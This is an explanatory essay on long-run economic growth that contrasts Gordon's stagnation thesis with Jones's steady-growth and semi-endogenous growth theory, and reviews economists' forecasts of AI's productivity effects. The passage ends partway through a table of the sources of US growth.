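# Is economic growth slowing down or speeding up? Output per worker, technological capability and the forecasting of AI's economic effects

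## What is being measured, and over how long

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Statisticians express it as a percentage change per year, adjusted for inflation. Sustained growth is recent. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2017) reckons that the world economy was close to stationary for about 97 percent of recorded history.

Economists disagree about how the growth rate is now changing. Some hold that it has fallen over the past half-century, and others that it has been steady since the 1870s. Those who look back ten thousand years say that it has risen and could rise again. These economists share much of the data. They disagree largely because they look at different spans of time, and because some measure what economies produce while others measure what their technology can do. The same disagreement affects forecasts of the economic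 effects of artificial intelligence (AI), since each forecast starts from some view of how earlier technologies affected growth.

### Output, productivity and capability

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added from producing goods and services in a country or region in a year. Value added is a producer's sales minus the cost of the materials and services it bought, so the flour in a loaf of bread is not counted twice. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run* covers the years 1 to 2025 and adjusts for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries. Dividing GDP by population gives GDP per person, the usual measure of average income. The measure has known faults, including how it handles free digital services.

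Output per worker, or labour productivity, is inflation-adjusted output divided by the labour used to produce it. Most official series measure labour in hours worked rather than number of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly US release, includes the hours of employees, business owners and unpaid family workers. If output rises by 3% while hours rise by 2%, labour productivity grows by about 1%. The most quoted US figure covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions and private households. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) puts that sector at roughly 76% of GDP in 2024.

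GDP per person and output per hour usually move together, but not always. When a larger share of the population takes paid work, GDP per person rises even if output per hour stays the same. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones attributes 0.2 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US GDP per person since the 1950s to the rising share of people in work.

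Total factor productivity (TFP) takes the accounting a step further. A worker with an excavator moves more earth than a worker with a shovel, so output per hour goes up whenever firms buy better equipment. TFP is the part of output growth left over once statisticians have allowed for extra labour, better-trained labour and extra capital. To calculate it, they combine labour and capital into one index of inputs, weight each by its share of total costs, and divide output by the result. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the figures for American private nonfarm business in 2025: output grew 2.6%, combined inputs grew 1.7%, and TFP grew 0.8% after rounding. The link between the two productivity measures is a sum:

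growth in labour productivity = TFP growth + contribution of capital per hour + contribution of labour composition

Labour composition here means the skill and experience of the workforce. In 2025 the three terms were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points, and labour productivity grew 2.2%. The terms again don't add up exactly because of rounding.

TFP is only a loose measure of the pace of technological progress, though economists often read it that way. Because it is a remainder, it also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale, the movement of resources between industries, and any error in measuring labour or capital. Sprague (2021), writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, likens it to dark matter, whose influence cosmologists can measure without knowing what it consists of.

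Gross world product (GWP) is the total output of the world economy in a year. Researchers calculate it for recent decades by adding up national accounts, but for the distant past they have to multiply an estimate of the world's population by an estimate of average income.

Technological capability is what machines or methods can do, or can do per dollar, whether or not the economy uses it. National accounts don't measure it, so researchers use engineering measures. The best known is the density of transistors on a computer chip, which doubled about every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, a growth rate that Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts at 35% a year. Capability can grow far more than output. Jones notes that an ordinary desktop computer now gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

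### Levels, growth rates and acceleration

Much confusion about growth comes from mixing up the size of an economy, the rate at which it grows, and changes in that rate. Acceleration means a rise in the percentage growth rate. Dividing 70 by that rate gives the approximate number of years an economy takes to double, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. If it starts at 100, it adds 2 units in the first year, and after 35 years it has reached 200 and adds 4 units a year. The yearly gain has doubled, and progress may well feel faster to the people living through it, but the growth rate is still 2%.

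An invention can also raise the level of output without any lasting effect on its growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while the bulb spread. Once everyone had one, growth returned to its earlier rate, but output per hour was permanently higher. The following table compares steady growth, a one-off gain like this and a true acceleration.

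| Year | Steady 2% a year | 2% a year, plus a one-off 10% gain spread over the first ten years | 2% a year for 35 years, then 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 122 |
| 35 | 200 | 220 | 200 |
| 70 | 400 | 440 | 789 |

The economy with the one-off gain grows at about 3% a year during its first ten years. An observer with only that decade of data could easily conclude that its growth had permanently accelerated. The economy that does accelerate looks ordinary until year 35. Short records are therefore weak evidence about lasting changes in growth, in either direction.

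Economists usually plot long series on a ratio scale, where each doubling takes up the same height. Steady growth then appears as a straight line and acceleration as a line that bends upwards.

### Decades, 150 years and ten thousand years

US productivity growth slowed twice between 1960 and 2018. According to Sprague, output per hour grew 3.0% a year from 1960 to 1973 and 1.1% a year from 1973 to 1981, then partially recovered to 1.7% a year until 1997. Growth rose to 3.3% a year until 2005, then fell to 1.4% a year between 2005 and 2018. TFP growth fell from 1.7% to 0.4% in this second slowdown. Sprague estimates the output lost since 2005, compared with growth at the long-run average, at $10.9 trillion, or $95,000 per worker.

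The slowdowns in US growth nearly disappear when growth is measured over 150 years. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) reports that US GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. That is nearly a 17-fold increase, about what steady growth of 2% a year would produce over 144 years (a factor of 17.3). Economists commonly use the United States to represent the "frontier", the countries with the most advanced technology, which cannot grow by copying richer ones.

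The recent slowdown in productivity growth cost trillions but is hard to see on a long-run chart. From 2005 to 2018, output per hour grew about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than its post-war average, which left it some 10% below the level it would otherwise have reached. That gap takes up less than a twentieth of the height of a chart that has to fit a 17-fold rise. The loss is still large for anyone living through it, so the long chart does little to refute those who worry about the recent decades.

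The steadiness over the longer span has shaped economic theory. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed a set of "stylised facts", broad regularities that any theory of growth ought to reproduce. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, restate them as follows:

- The growth rates of output per worker and of capital per worker have no trend.
- The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the share of GDP paid to the owners of capital have no trend either.

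A growth rate without a trend neither rises nor falls. Kaldor's other regularities are linked, because capital's share of income equals its rate of return multiplied by the ratio of capital to output. If the capital stock is worth three years of output and earns 11% a year, its owners receive 33% of income for as long as both numbers hold. This part of Kaldor's list now fits the data less well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers in American nonfarm business received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

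Over the past ten thousand years, growth has sped up. World output grew by a tiny fraction of a percent a year for most of that time and has grown by a few percent a year in the modern period. Asterisk's *GDP*, an essay on estimates of ancient income, puts the income of a modern Roman at around 26 times that of a Roman in the year 1. Spread evenly over two millennia, that rise would be only 0.16% a year, but most of it came after 1800. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that constant growth, the regularity at the centre of modern theory, looks like a historical anomaly on this scale. Jones himself accepts the longer record. In their 2010 update of Kaldor's list, he and Paul Romer include "accelerating growth" as one of the new facts and apply it to both population and GDP per person over thousands of years.

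### Why more output used to mean more people

The rise in world output before 1800 was mostly a rise in population. The usual explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus, an English economist who wrote about population in 1798. Suppose a valley feeds 1,000 people at a bare living, and a better plough doubles the harvest. At first everyone eats twice as well. More children survive, the population grows, and each family has less land to work. The population stops growing when income per person has fallen back to a bare living, at around 2,000 people. Total output has doubled but output per person is unchanged, so a historian who looked only at incomes would miss the improvement in technology.

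The same mechanism could make total output accelerate. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and their inventions support a still larger population. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, argues that this loop explains the 10,000-year acceleration, and that its breakdown explains the 150 years of steady frontier growth. The loop broke down with the demographic transition, when families in richer societies began to have fewer children. Extra output then raised incomes without a matching increase in the number of potential inventors. If Davidson is right, the two records do not conflict, and whether growth accelerates again depends largely on whether something other than population growth could restart the loop.

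The ancient figures need careful handling. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, built the series that much of this work relies on by multiplying population estimates by estimates of income per person. There was little income data for the years before 1820, so one of his two methods assumes a constant relationship between population growth and income, and infers income from population growth. A series made that way cannot serve as independent proof that incomes followed population. Its early acceleration rests mainly on the population estimates, which agree fairly well with one another, although one author's figure for around 5000 BC is about eight times the others. There is little to check the series against. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found that only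 De Long's series and the Maddison Project's came close to best practice.

### Four positions

Knowledge at Wharton summarises the long debate between Robert Gordon and Mokyr, who are colleagues at Northwestern University. Gordon holds that the great advances came in the last two centuries, that later gains merely refined them, and that US growth will not return to its former strength. Jones is the leading proponent of the view that growth is steady. He argues that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived without lifting the rate above 2%, though they may have kept it from falling. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Robin Hanson, 1998) supports the acceleration view. It describes world output since prehistory as a succession of growth modes, each much faster than the one before, so another could follow. Mokyr bases his argument on technological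 capability. He thinks science and technology now work so closely together that the best days for growth are still to come.

These are leanings more than sealed camps. Jones, for one, thinks it quite possible that AI will raise the growth rate.

*Economists vs. Scientists on Long-Term Growth*, by the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff (2018), was an early statement of the disagreement. Rogoff observed that most economic forecasters had shrugged off recent progress in AI, such as a chess program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself the game. They believed that advanced economies could not repeat the dynamism of 1995 to 2005, let alone that of the 1950s and 1960s. Many scientists, especially younger ones, thought that basic knowledge was advancing as fast as ever and that practical applications were just slow to follow. Both groups could have been right, because the forecasters were talking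 about output and the scientists about knowledge.

Rogoff thought that neither profession had much of a track record in long-term prediction. In the text that the World Economic Forum republished, he guessed that a significant pickup in productivity growth over the next five years was quite plausible. He pointed to railways and electricity, which businesses had taken a very long time to learn to use well. American output per hour has grown faster since then, though the pandemic during that period makes it hard to tell why. It rose 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, against 1.5% a year over the twelve years before. The average since 1947 is 2.2%.

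## The case for stagnation: output per worker has grown more slowly since 1970

Economists who say that growth has stagnated mean that output per worker in rich countries has kept growing since about 1970, but much more slowly than in the half-century before. Robert Gordon has made the fullest case in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), which follows US living standards from 1870 and forecasts slow growth to 2040.

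### Gordon's growth accounting

Gordon measures output per hour for the whole economy, including government, so his rates differ a little from the business-sector rates featured in official releases. The table combines output-per-hour rates from two of his papers, *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) and *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (2018), with his TFP estimates as reported in MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016). The TFP figure for 1890–1920 is approximate because it is derived from Gordon's remark that the rate for 1920–70 was almost triple the earlier one.

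| Period | Output per hour, % a year | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50 | about 0.65 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 1.89 |
| 1970–1994 | 1.50 (for 1970–96) | 0.57 |
| 1994–2004 | 2.26 | 1.03 |
| After 2004 | 0.93 (for 2006–16) | 0.40 (for 2004–14) |

Output per hour doubles in about 25 years if it grows at 2.82% a year, and in 75 years at 0.93%. If the 1920–70 rate had continued, an hour of American work in 2014 would have produced about two-thirds more than it did.

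Other researchers find the same pattern. Chicago Booth puts growth at 2.7% a year for the first 25 post-war years and 1.5% for 1974 to 1994. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) finds that growth in the business sector fell from 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2004–15, and attributes 60 to 65% of that fall to slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

Gordon explains these rates by splitting them into contributions from education, capital per hour and TFP. Better education and extra capital per hour added about as much to growth in 1890–1920 and 1970–2014 as in 1920–70, so almost all the extra growth of the middle period came from TFP, which Gordon treats as the best available proxy for innovation. He concludes that new technology raised production far more between 1920 and 1970 than before or since.

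That conclusion is less certain than the accounting behind it, because TFP reflects much besides technology. Gordon himself attributes the mid-century peak partly to unions, higher wages and shorter hours, which he argues raised productivity in the 1930s, and partly to the war, when factories under pressure found better methods and the number of machine tools in American industry doubled. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2016) agrees that TFP growth peaked in the second and third quarters of the twentieth century, but is not persuaded that there was a wartime leap. If Gordon is right about the war and the unions, some of the later slowdown reflects the end of unusual circumstances rather than a decline in the quality of inventions.

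### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon distinguishes three industrial revolutions. The first, between 1770 and 1830, brought steam engines, railways and mechanised cotton spinning. The second, roughly between 1870 and 1940, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, the telephone, modern chemicals, antibiotics and clean running water. The third, since 1960, has brought computers, the internet and mobile phones. He ranks the second far above the others. In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), he describes a century in which American life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72 years, while machines took over much of the heavy work on farms and in homes. Infant mortality fell from 22% in 1890 to under 1% after 1950.

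Many of these changes have a natural end point. A family with running water no longer has to carry pails. People moved from farms to cities once. Central heating and air conditioning brought indoor temperatures to a comfortable level, where they stay. Travel sped up from the horse and the sailing ship to the Boeing 707 of 1958, but airliners have become no faster since. Like the light bulb, each change brought a one-off gain, and growth was fast while many such gains were arriving together.

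Gordon thinks digital technology has changed a narrower part of life: entertainment, communication and the handling of information. It did transform offices, where clerks in 1970 retyped whole documents to correct them and by 2005 had networked computers with flat screens. He thinks office work changed little over the next ten years. Shops had adopted barcode scanners and banks cash machines well before 2000, and the country still had 97,000 bank branches. Food, clothing, housing and transport improved more slowly after 1970 than before.

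The Bush Center's *Gordon's challenge to growth believers* describes a choice Gordon gives audiences to make the point. They can keep everything invented before 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, or keep everything invented since but lose the plumbing. Audiences laugh because the answer is so obvious. But the choice sets about a decade of inventions against all earlier ones, and an audience in 1960 would also have chosen plumbing over everything invented since 1950. The test shows that sanitation is valuable, but it can't show whether invention has become less productive.

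Gordon does not think inventors have run out of ideas. He notes that the number of US patents issued rose by 27.9% between 2006 and 2016, faster than in earlier decades, while productivity growth slumped. Part of his explanation is that important ideas now take more researchers to find.

### The headwinds

Gordon also lists forces that would slow income growth even if innovation kept its pace. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he named six "headwinds": demography, education, inequality, globalisation, energy and the environment, and debt. In his forecast for 2015 to 2040, he estimates the effects of four of them and subtracts these in turn from 1.38% a year, the average growth of output per hour in 1970–94 and 2004–15.

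| Deduction | Points a year | What remains | Forecast for 2015–40, % a year | Actual, 1920–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education rising more slowly | 0.18 | Output per hour | 1.20 | 2.26 |
| Fewer hours per person, mainly from retirement | 0.40 | Output per person | 0.80 | 2.11 |
| Rising inequality | 0.40 | Median income per person | 0.40 | 1.82 |
| Tax rises or benefit cuts to contain public debt | 0.10 | Median disposable income per person | 0.30 | 1.69 |

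Journalists often quoted the last figure, 0.3%. It is a forecast of growth in a typical American's disposable income, and most of the deductions behind it have nothing to do with technology. Only the deduction for education affects output per hour. Gordon's forecast for output per hour is much less bleak. At 1.2% a year, it would be 35% higher in 2040 than in 2015, compared with about 75% higher at the 1920–2014 rate.

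Gordon's forecast also depends on his leaving out 1994 to 2004, which he does because he considers the shift from paper to computers a one-off. If he had included those years, the average since 1970 would have been 1.62%, and the forecast for output per hour about 1.4%.

The evidence on education is strong. Average schooling rose from 7.6 years in 1915 to 12.5 in 1980, but only to 14.0 by 2016. Once nearly everyone finishes high school, rising completion rates can no longer add to growth. But the effect is modest. Gordon cites estimates that education added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in 1960–80 and 0.26 points in 1980–2005, a drop of 0.15 points, while productivity growth slowed by more than a full point after 1970. Gordon's deduction for inequality is less secure. He had subtracted 0.40 points a year, but the most complete income data in the same paper show that the income of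 the bottom 90% of adults, after taxes and benefits, grew only 0.25 points a year more slowly than the average between 2000 and 2014.

### Cowen and Vollrath on the causes

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, reached a similar diagnosis before Gordon's book appeared. In *The Great Stagnation* (2011) he argued that the United States had grown rich on "low-hanging fruit": free land, the great technologies of the industrial age, and large numbers of bright children who had had little schooling. He thought the country had used up most of these sources of growth by the 1970s, and that the internet had brought much enjoyment but relatively little income or employment. Unlike Gordon, he expected new breakthroughs to end the stagnation eventually. In 2016 he questioned how Gordon could know they wouldn't happen, and told MIT Technology Review that big advances in AI, biotechnology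 or mental health might be 15 to 20 years off.

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, accepts that growth has slowed but denies that this is a failure. In *Fully Grown* (2020) he traces most of the slowdown in US GDP per person since 2000 to choices people make once they are well off. They have fewer children, so two or three decades later there are fewer workers per retiree. They also spend a growing share of their income on services such as health care and education, where productivity rises slowly.

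The shift from goods to services can reduce overall growth even when productivity growth has not slowed in any industry. Suppose goods make up 60% of an economy and services 40%, and productivity rises 3% a year in goods and 1% in services, so overall growth is 2.2%. If goods become so cheap and plentiful that services grow to 70% of spending, overall growth falls to 1.6%, although productivity in each sector is rising as fast as before.

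Gordon's own figures partly support Vollrath. US output per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1970 to 2006, but by only 0.35% a year from 2006 to 2016. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.78 percentage points of that slowdown, and fewer hours of work per person for 0.62. The share of Americans in the labour force fell by 3.2 percentage points between 2007 and 2017, and ageing explains 2.5 of them. But some of the remaining decline is hard to describe as success. The participation rate of men aged 25 to 54 has fallen from 98% in the 1950s to 88%, which Gordon links to the loss of stable jobs and to drug use.

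Vollrath's account also explains slower growth in GDP per person better than slower growth in output per hour. When people retire, hours fall along with output, so retirement alone does not necessarily reduce output per hour. Retirement cannot explain why productivity growth fell in the 1970s, when the large post-war generation was entering the workforce.

### The slowdown in other rich countries

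Growth also slowed in other rich countries, which suggests that the causes were not peculiar to the United States. Gordon compares growth in output per hour in the US with that in 15 Western European countries and five East Asian economies: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore.

| Growth, % a year | East Asia (five economies) | Western Europe (15 countries) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
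| 1950–70 | 6.71 | 4.76 | 2.61 |
| 1970–96 | 3.47 | 2.73 | 1.50 |
| 1996–2006 | 2.47 | 1.50 | 2.38 |
| 2006–16 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.93 |

Output per hour in Western Europe doubled every 15 years at the early growth rate, but would take about 127 years to double at the latest rate. Chad Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026) also describes a slowdown in most of the world's economies since the mid-to-late 2000s.

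Gordon takes the decline across all three regions as a sign that recent inventions have had a weaker effect. But he also notes that Europe and East Asia were rebuilding after the war and adopting technologies that Americans already had, which explains the early decades better. This catch-up growth had to slow as the gap closed, whatever was happening to invention. The drop after 2006 is stronger evidence for his view because it also occurred in the United States, the leading economy, though the 2008 financial crisis affected all three regions.

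In the decade before, European productivity growth fell while American growth rose, even though European firms could buy the same computers as American ones. Technology alone does not easily explain this difference, and how firms use it evidently matters too. Gordon says that economists do not understand the reasons well.

### How much depends on the starting date

The size of the slowdown depends on which years are compared. US business productivity grew 1.3% a year in 2004–15, which was 1.9 percentage points slower than in the preceding boom but only about 0.2 points slower than in 1974–94. Data starting in 1950 show growth falling from a sustained high rate. Extending the data back to 1890 shows that growth rose to that rate and then fell back to near its earlier level, with output per hour growing slightly faster in 1970–2014 (1.62% a year) than in 1890–1920 (1.50%).

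Gordon accepts this. He never treats 1920 to 1970 as normal, and he calls the century after 1870 unique in human history. He quotes the economist Solomon Fabricant, who in 1961 was already calling the faster growth since the First World War one of the most interesting facts of the record. On this reading, growth since 1970 has gone back to something like its rate before 1920. "Stagnation" is a poor word for that, and judging the later decades by the middle of the twentieth century makes them look more disappointing than the full record warrants.

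The choice of measure has a similar effect. The hump in productivity growth is hard to see in a chart of US income per person since 1870, such as the one in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), partly because changes in working time offset it. Between 1920 and 1970 hours of work per person fell by 0.36% a year, so output per person grew more slowly (2.46%) than output per hour (2.82%). From 1970 to 2006 hours per person stopped falling, largely because more women took paid jobs, so growth in output per person slowed by only 0.71 percentage points, while growth in output per hour slowed by 1.07.

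One of the better arguments on Gordon's side is that some of the steadiness of American incomes after 1970 came from a rise in the share of people working, which cannot continue indefinitely. When that share fell after 2006, growth in output per person dropped to 0.35% a year. Gordon compares years with similar unemployment, 4.6% in 2006 and 4.7% at the end of 2016, so the recession in between should not distort the figure much.

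### From past inventions to future ones

Gordon's account of past growth is more convincing than his forecast. Electric light, sewers and engines could each transform life only once, but the same is true of every invention, including future ones. His examples show that one set of gains has run out, but they give no reason to think that another set of equal size won't follow.

To rule that out, Gordon would need a theory of where great inventions come from, and his critics think he has none. Jason Crawford (2020), who writes about the history of progress, compares the book to a murder mystery in which nobody catches the murderer. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu complained to MIT Technology Review that the book treats innovation as "manna from heaven". He called the technologies then five to ten years from use "amazingly rich" and saw no easy argument that they would fail to raise productivity.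 Mokyr also objects that Gordon underrates what science now makes possible.

In *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article* (2016), Gordon replies that the book is "mainly about the past". He also argues that a 25-year forecast need not guess at unknown inventions, because the important ones will already be visible. In 2018 he picked out 3-D printing, driverless vehicles, robots and AI, and expected all four to spread gradually. This method is reasonable, but it depends on judging early versions well. His examples of AI were voice menus on customer-service lines and Amazon's book recommendations. For robots, he cited a 2015 contest in which the winner took 45 minutes to do chores that a person could finish in ten.

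Gordon's forecasting record suggests caution about both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, he forecast that business productivity would grow 2.05% a year from 2007 to 2027. That was too optimistic for the 2010s, when it grew about 1.5% a year, according to Syverson. Gordon lowered his forecast during those slow years, and growth later picked up. An economist who extended the 1920–70 trend in 1970 would have made a larger error.

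Gordon also argues in his 2012 paper that there was almost no growth before 1750, so nothing guarantees that growth will continue, and the past 250 years could prove to be a unique episode. This is a sound warning against assuming permanent growth, but an observer in 1750 who relied on the historical record would have wrongly predicted no growth.

### What Gordon and Cowen expect from AI

Gordon was still sceptical about AI in March 2025. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He expected it to raise productivity, but much less than electricity or computers had, and he doubted that it could automate enough tasks to matter for the whole economy. He said he would be happy to be wrong.

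Gordon also bet $400 against Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist. According to Geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in US private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely because, by his count, productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s.

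Gordon has since changed his mind about the bet and now says that he is "clearly going to lose", according to a news briefing from the staffing company Kelly Services. He also estimates that about a third of American white-collar jobs will change fundamentally or disappear within five years. In 2018 he had called a forecast of mass job losses by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne implausible. Frey has become doubtful about productivity growth. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he points out that the US has had just one short burst of fast productivity growth since the 1970s, and he thinks AI is unlikely to equal even that.

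If Gordon lost the bet, it would count against his forecast more than against his explanation of the past. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Gordon's history also already includes a ten-year revival that faded, so one good decade is compatible with his view of digital technology, though two or three in a row would not be.

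Cowen has changed his view less, perhaps because he always expected the stagnation to end. He now forecasts that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to US growth. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), a summary of a January interview, his reason is that roughly half the economy, including government, universities and health care, is slow to change. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a later talk in which he expected growth of about 2.5% instead of 2%, with "human bottlenecks" limiting the increase. An extra half point a year is small beside the predictions of some AI companies, but over fifty years it would make the economy about 28% larger than it would otherwise have been.

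## The case for steady growth: about 2% a year through every wave of invention

Economists who call growth steady usually measure income per person from 1870 onward, whereas Gordon measures output per hour. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) called the chart of US incomes over the last 150 years one of his favourites in economics. On a ratio scale, it is nearly a straight line rising 2% a year, even though electricity, antibiotics and the smartphone all came into widespread use during that period.

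### The trend and the departures from it

*The Facts of Economic Growth* gives these averages for US GDP per person. Several of the dates are business-cycle peaks, which keeps recessions from distorting the comparison.

| Period | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03 |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 |

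The starting date matters here, as it does for output per hour. The figures look like stagnation with one interruption if the record starts in 1950. If it starts in 1870, the two slow periods look normal, because growth in them was close to the 1.76% rate before 1929. Growth since 1950 has gone up and down, so Jones warns against splitting the record at 1929 and claiming an acceleration, though the figures allow it.

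The largest departure from the trend was the Great Depression, when GDP per person fell by nearly 20% in four years. By 1939 GDP per person was already passing its previous peak, and Jones finds the recovery as remarkable as the fall. In 1995 he calculated that if an economist in 1929 had drawn a straight trend through the data from 1880 and extended it to 1987, the income forecast for that year would have missed by only about 5%.

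The figures in the table fit the trend less well. If income had kept growing after 1929 at its 1870–1929 average rate, it would have been about 30% lower in 2007 than it was. "Steady" therefore means within about half a percentage point of 2% over long periods. The table also stops just before the financial crisis, so it leaves out most of the decade when, by Gordon's count, output per person grew only 0.35% a year. Jones acknowledged in his San Francisco talk that growth has slowed in the last couple of decades.

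### Growth as research productivity times research effort

Jones's explanation of the trend starts from an insight that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize in 2018. Most goods are "rival", meaning that one person's use of a laptop, for example, prevents anyone else from using it, but any number of people can use the same idea at once. A firm has to buy a million computers to equip a million workers, but programmers need to write a spreadsheet program only once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per person.

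Ideas come from people who look for them, so growth depends on how many people are looking and how much each of them finds:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity here means the percentage growth per researcher. Suppose 100 plant breeders raise a crop's yield by 2% a year. If it later takes 200 breeders to do the same, research productivity has halved, even if the later breeders are just as able.

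Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested the assumption in Romer's model and its early successors that research productivity stays constant, so that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. They estimated the "effective" number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then compared it with growth in the technology the researchers were working on.

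Computer chips are their best-known case. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Under the older models, growth should also have risen 18-fold, to about 630% a year. It stayed at 35%, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much percentage growth as in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues compared TFP growth with research effort across the US economy since the 1930s. Effort rose more than twentyfold while growth held steady or declined. They also examined yields of corn, cotton, soybeans and wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the records of individual companies. In almost every case, the same percentage improvement took more and more research.

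Research productivity can fall across a whole economy without ideas getting harder to find, because researchers may be spread over more products. Suppose an economy has ten products, with ten researchers working on each. If it expands to a hundred products, still with ten researchers each, total research effort rises tenfold but every product improves at its old rate, so growth per researcher falls sharply. Several growth models rely on this mechanism. Bloom and colleagues' results for separate technologies count against it, because research productivity also fell within single product lines.

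Research effort is hard to measure, however. Most recorded research takes place in manufacturing, which employs less than 10% of American workers, and statisticians seldom count the work of starting a new kind of business. If firms once did more of their research informally, the recorded rise in effort is too large. Jones accepts that research, properly measured, might not have grown as a share of employment. This is less of a problem for the evidence on chips, because the companies that did the work are well known.

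### The equation for new ideas

Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, turns these findings into a theory. Its central equation is:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the stock of ideas and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is zero, A has no effect on the right-hand side and research productivity never falls. If β is positive, every advance makes the next percentage point of growth harder to achieve.

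Jones reports the values of β that fit the data. The last column shows what they imply if there is no duplication (λ = 1).

| Technology | β | Researchers needed to keep the same percentage growth after A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| US economy | about 3 | 8 times as many |
| Corn and soybeans | about 6 or 7 | 64 to 128 times as many |

The average across the cases is also about 3. The difficulty of finding new ideas has therefore grown most slowly in chips, the most famous example. Research effort on chips still had to rise 18-fold because chip density doubled so many times.

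A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the word "harder" because it applies only if the benchmark is constant percentage growth. The same one-bushel gain raises a yield of 50 bushels by 2% but a yield of 100 by only 1%. In the equation, the absolute gain per researcher rises as knowledge accumulates if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. The objection is right about chips, where a researcher today adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, but it fails for the economy as a whole, where even absolute gains have become harder to achieve.

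### From population growth to income growth

The equation also determines how fast an economy can grow in the long run:

1. The stock of ideas can grow at a constant rate only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Otherwise their ratio, which is the growth rate, would change.
2. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^β at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives: growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of R.
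3. If a fixed share of the population does research, R grows at the same rate as the population, n.
4. Output per person is proportional to A^σ, where σ (sigma) measures how much ideas matter in production. It therefore grows σ times as fast as A.

Putting the steps together gives:

long-run growth of income per person = (λ × σ ÷ β) × n = γn

If λ = 1, σ = 1 and β = 3, then γ (gamma) is one-third, and population growth of 1% a year raises income per person by about 0.33% a year. Over 70 years, the population doubles and income per person rises by 26%. If income per person grew by 2% a year, it would quadruple over the same period.

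Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. Growth comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the theory takes as given. The population that matters is the combined population of all the countries contributing ideas. Luxembourg, for example, can use ideas developed elsewhere, so comparing one country's population growth with its income growth is a poor test of the theory.

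A one-off increase in the share of people doing research raises growth only temporarily. If it lifts the growth of ideas from 1% to 2% a year, Jones calculates that half of the increase in growth is gone after 14 years when β is 3, and after 203 years with the value of β for chips. Income is permanently higher in both cases, but growth eventually returns to 1%.

### Why growth has been 2% and not 0.3%

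US growth since 1950 has been about 2% a year, roughly six times the long-run rate in the worked example. Jones explains the gap by breaking that 2% down by source.

| Source of growth since the 1950s | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Rising share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
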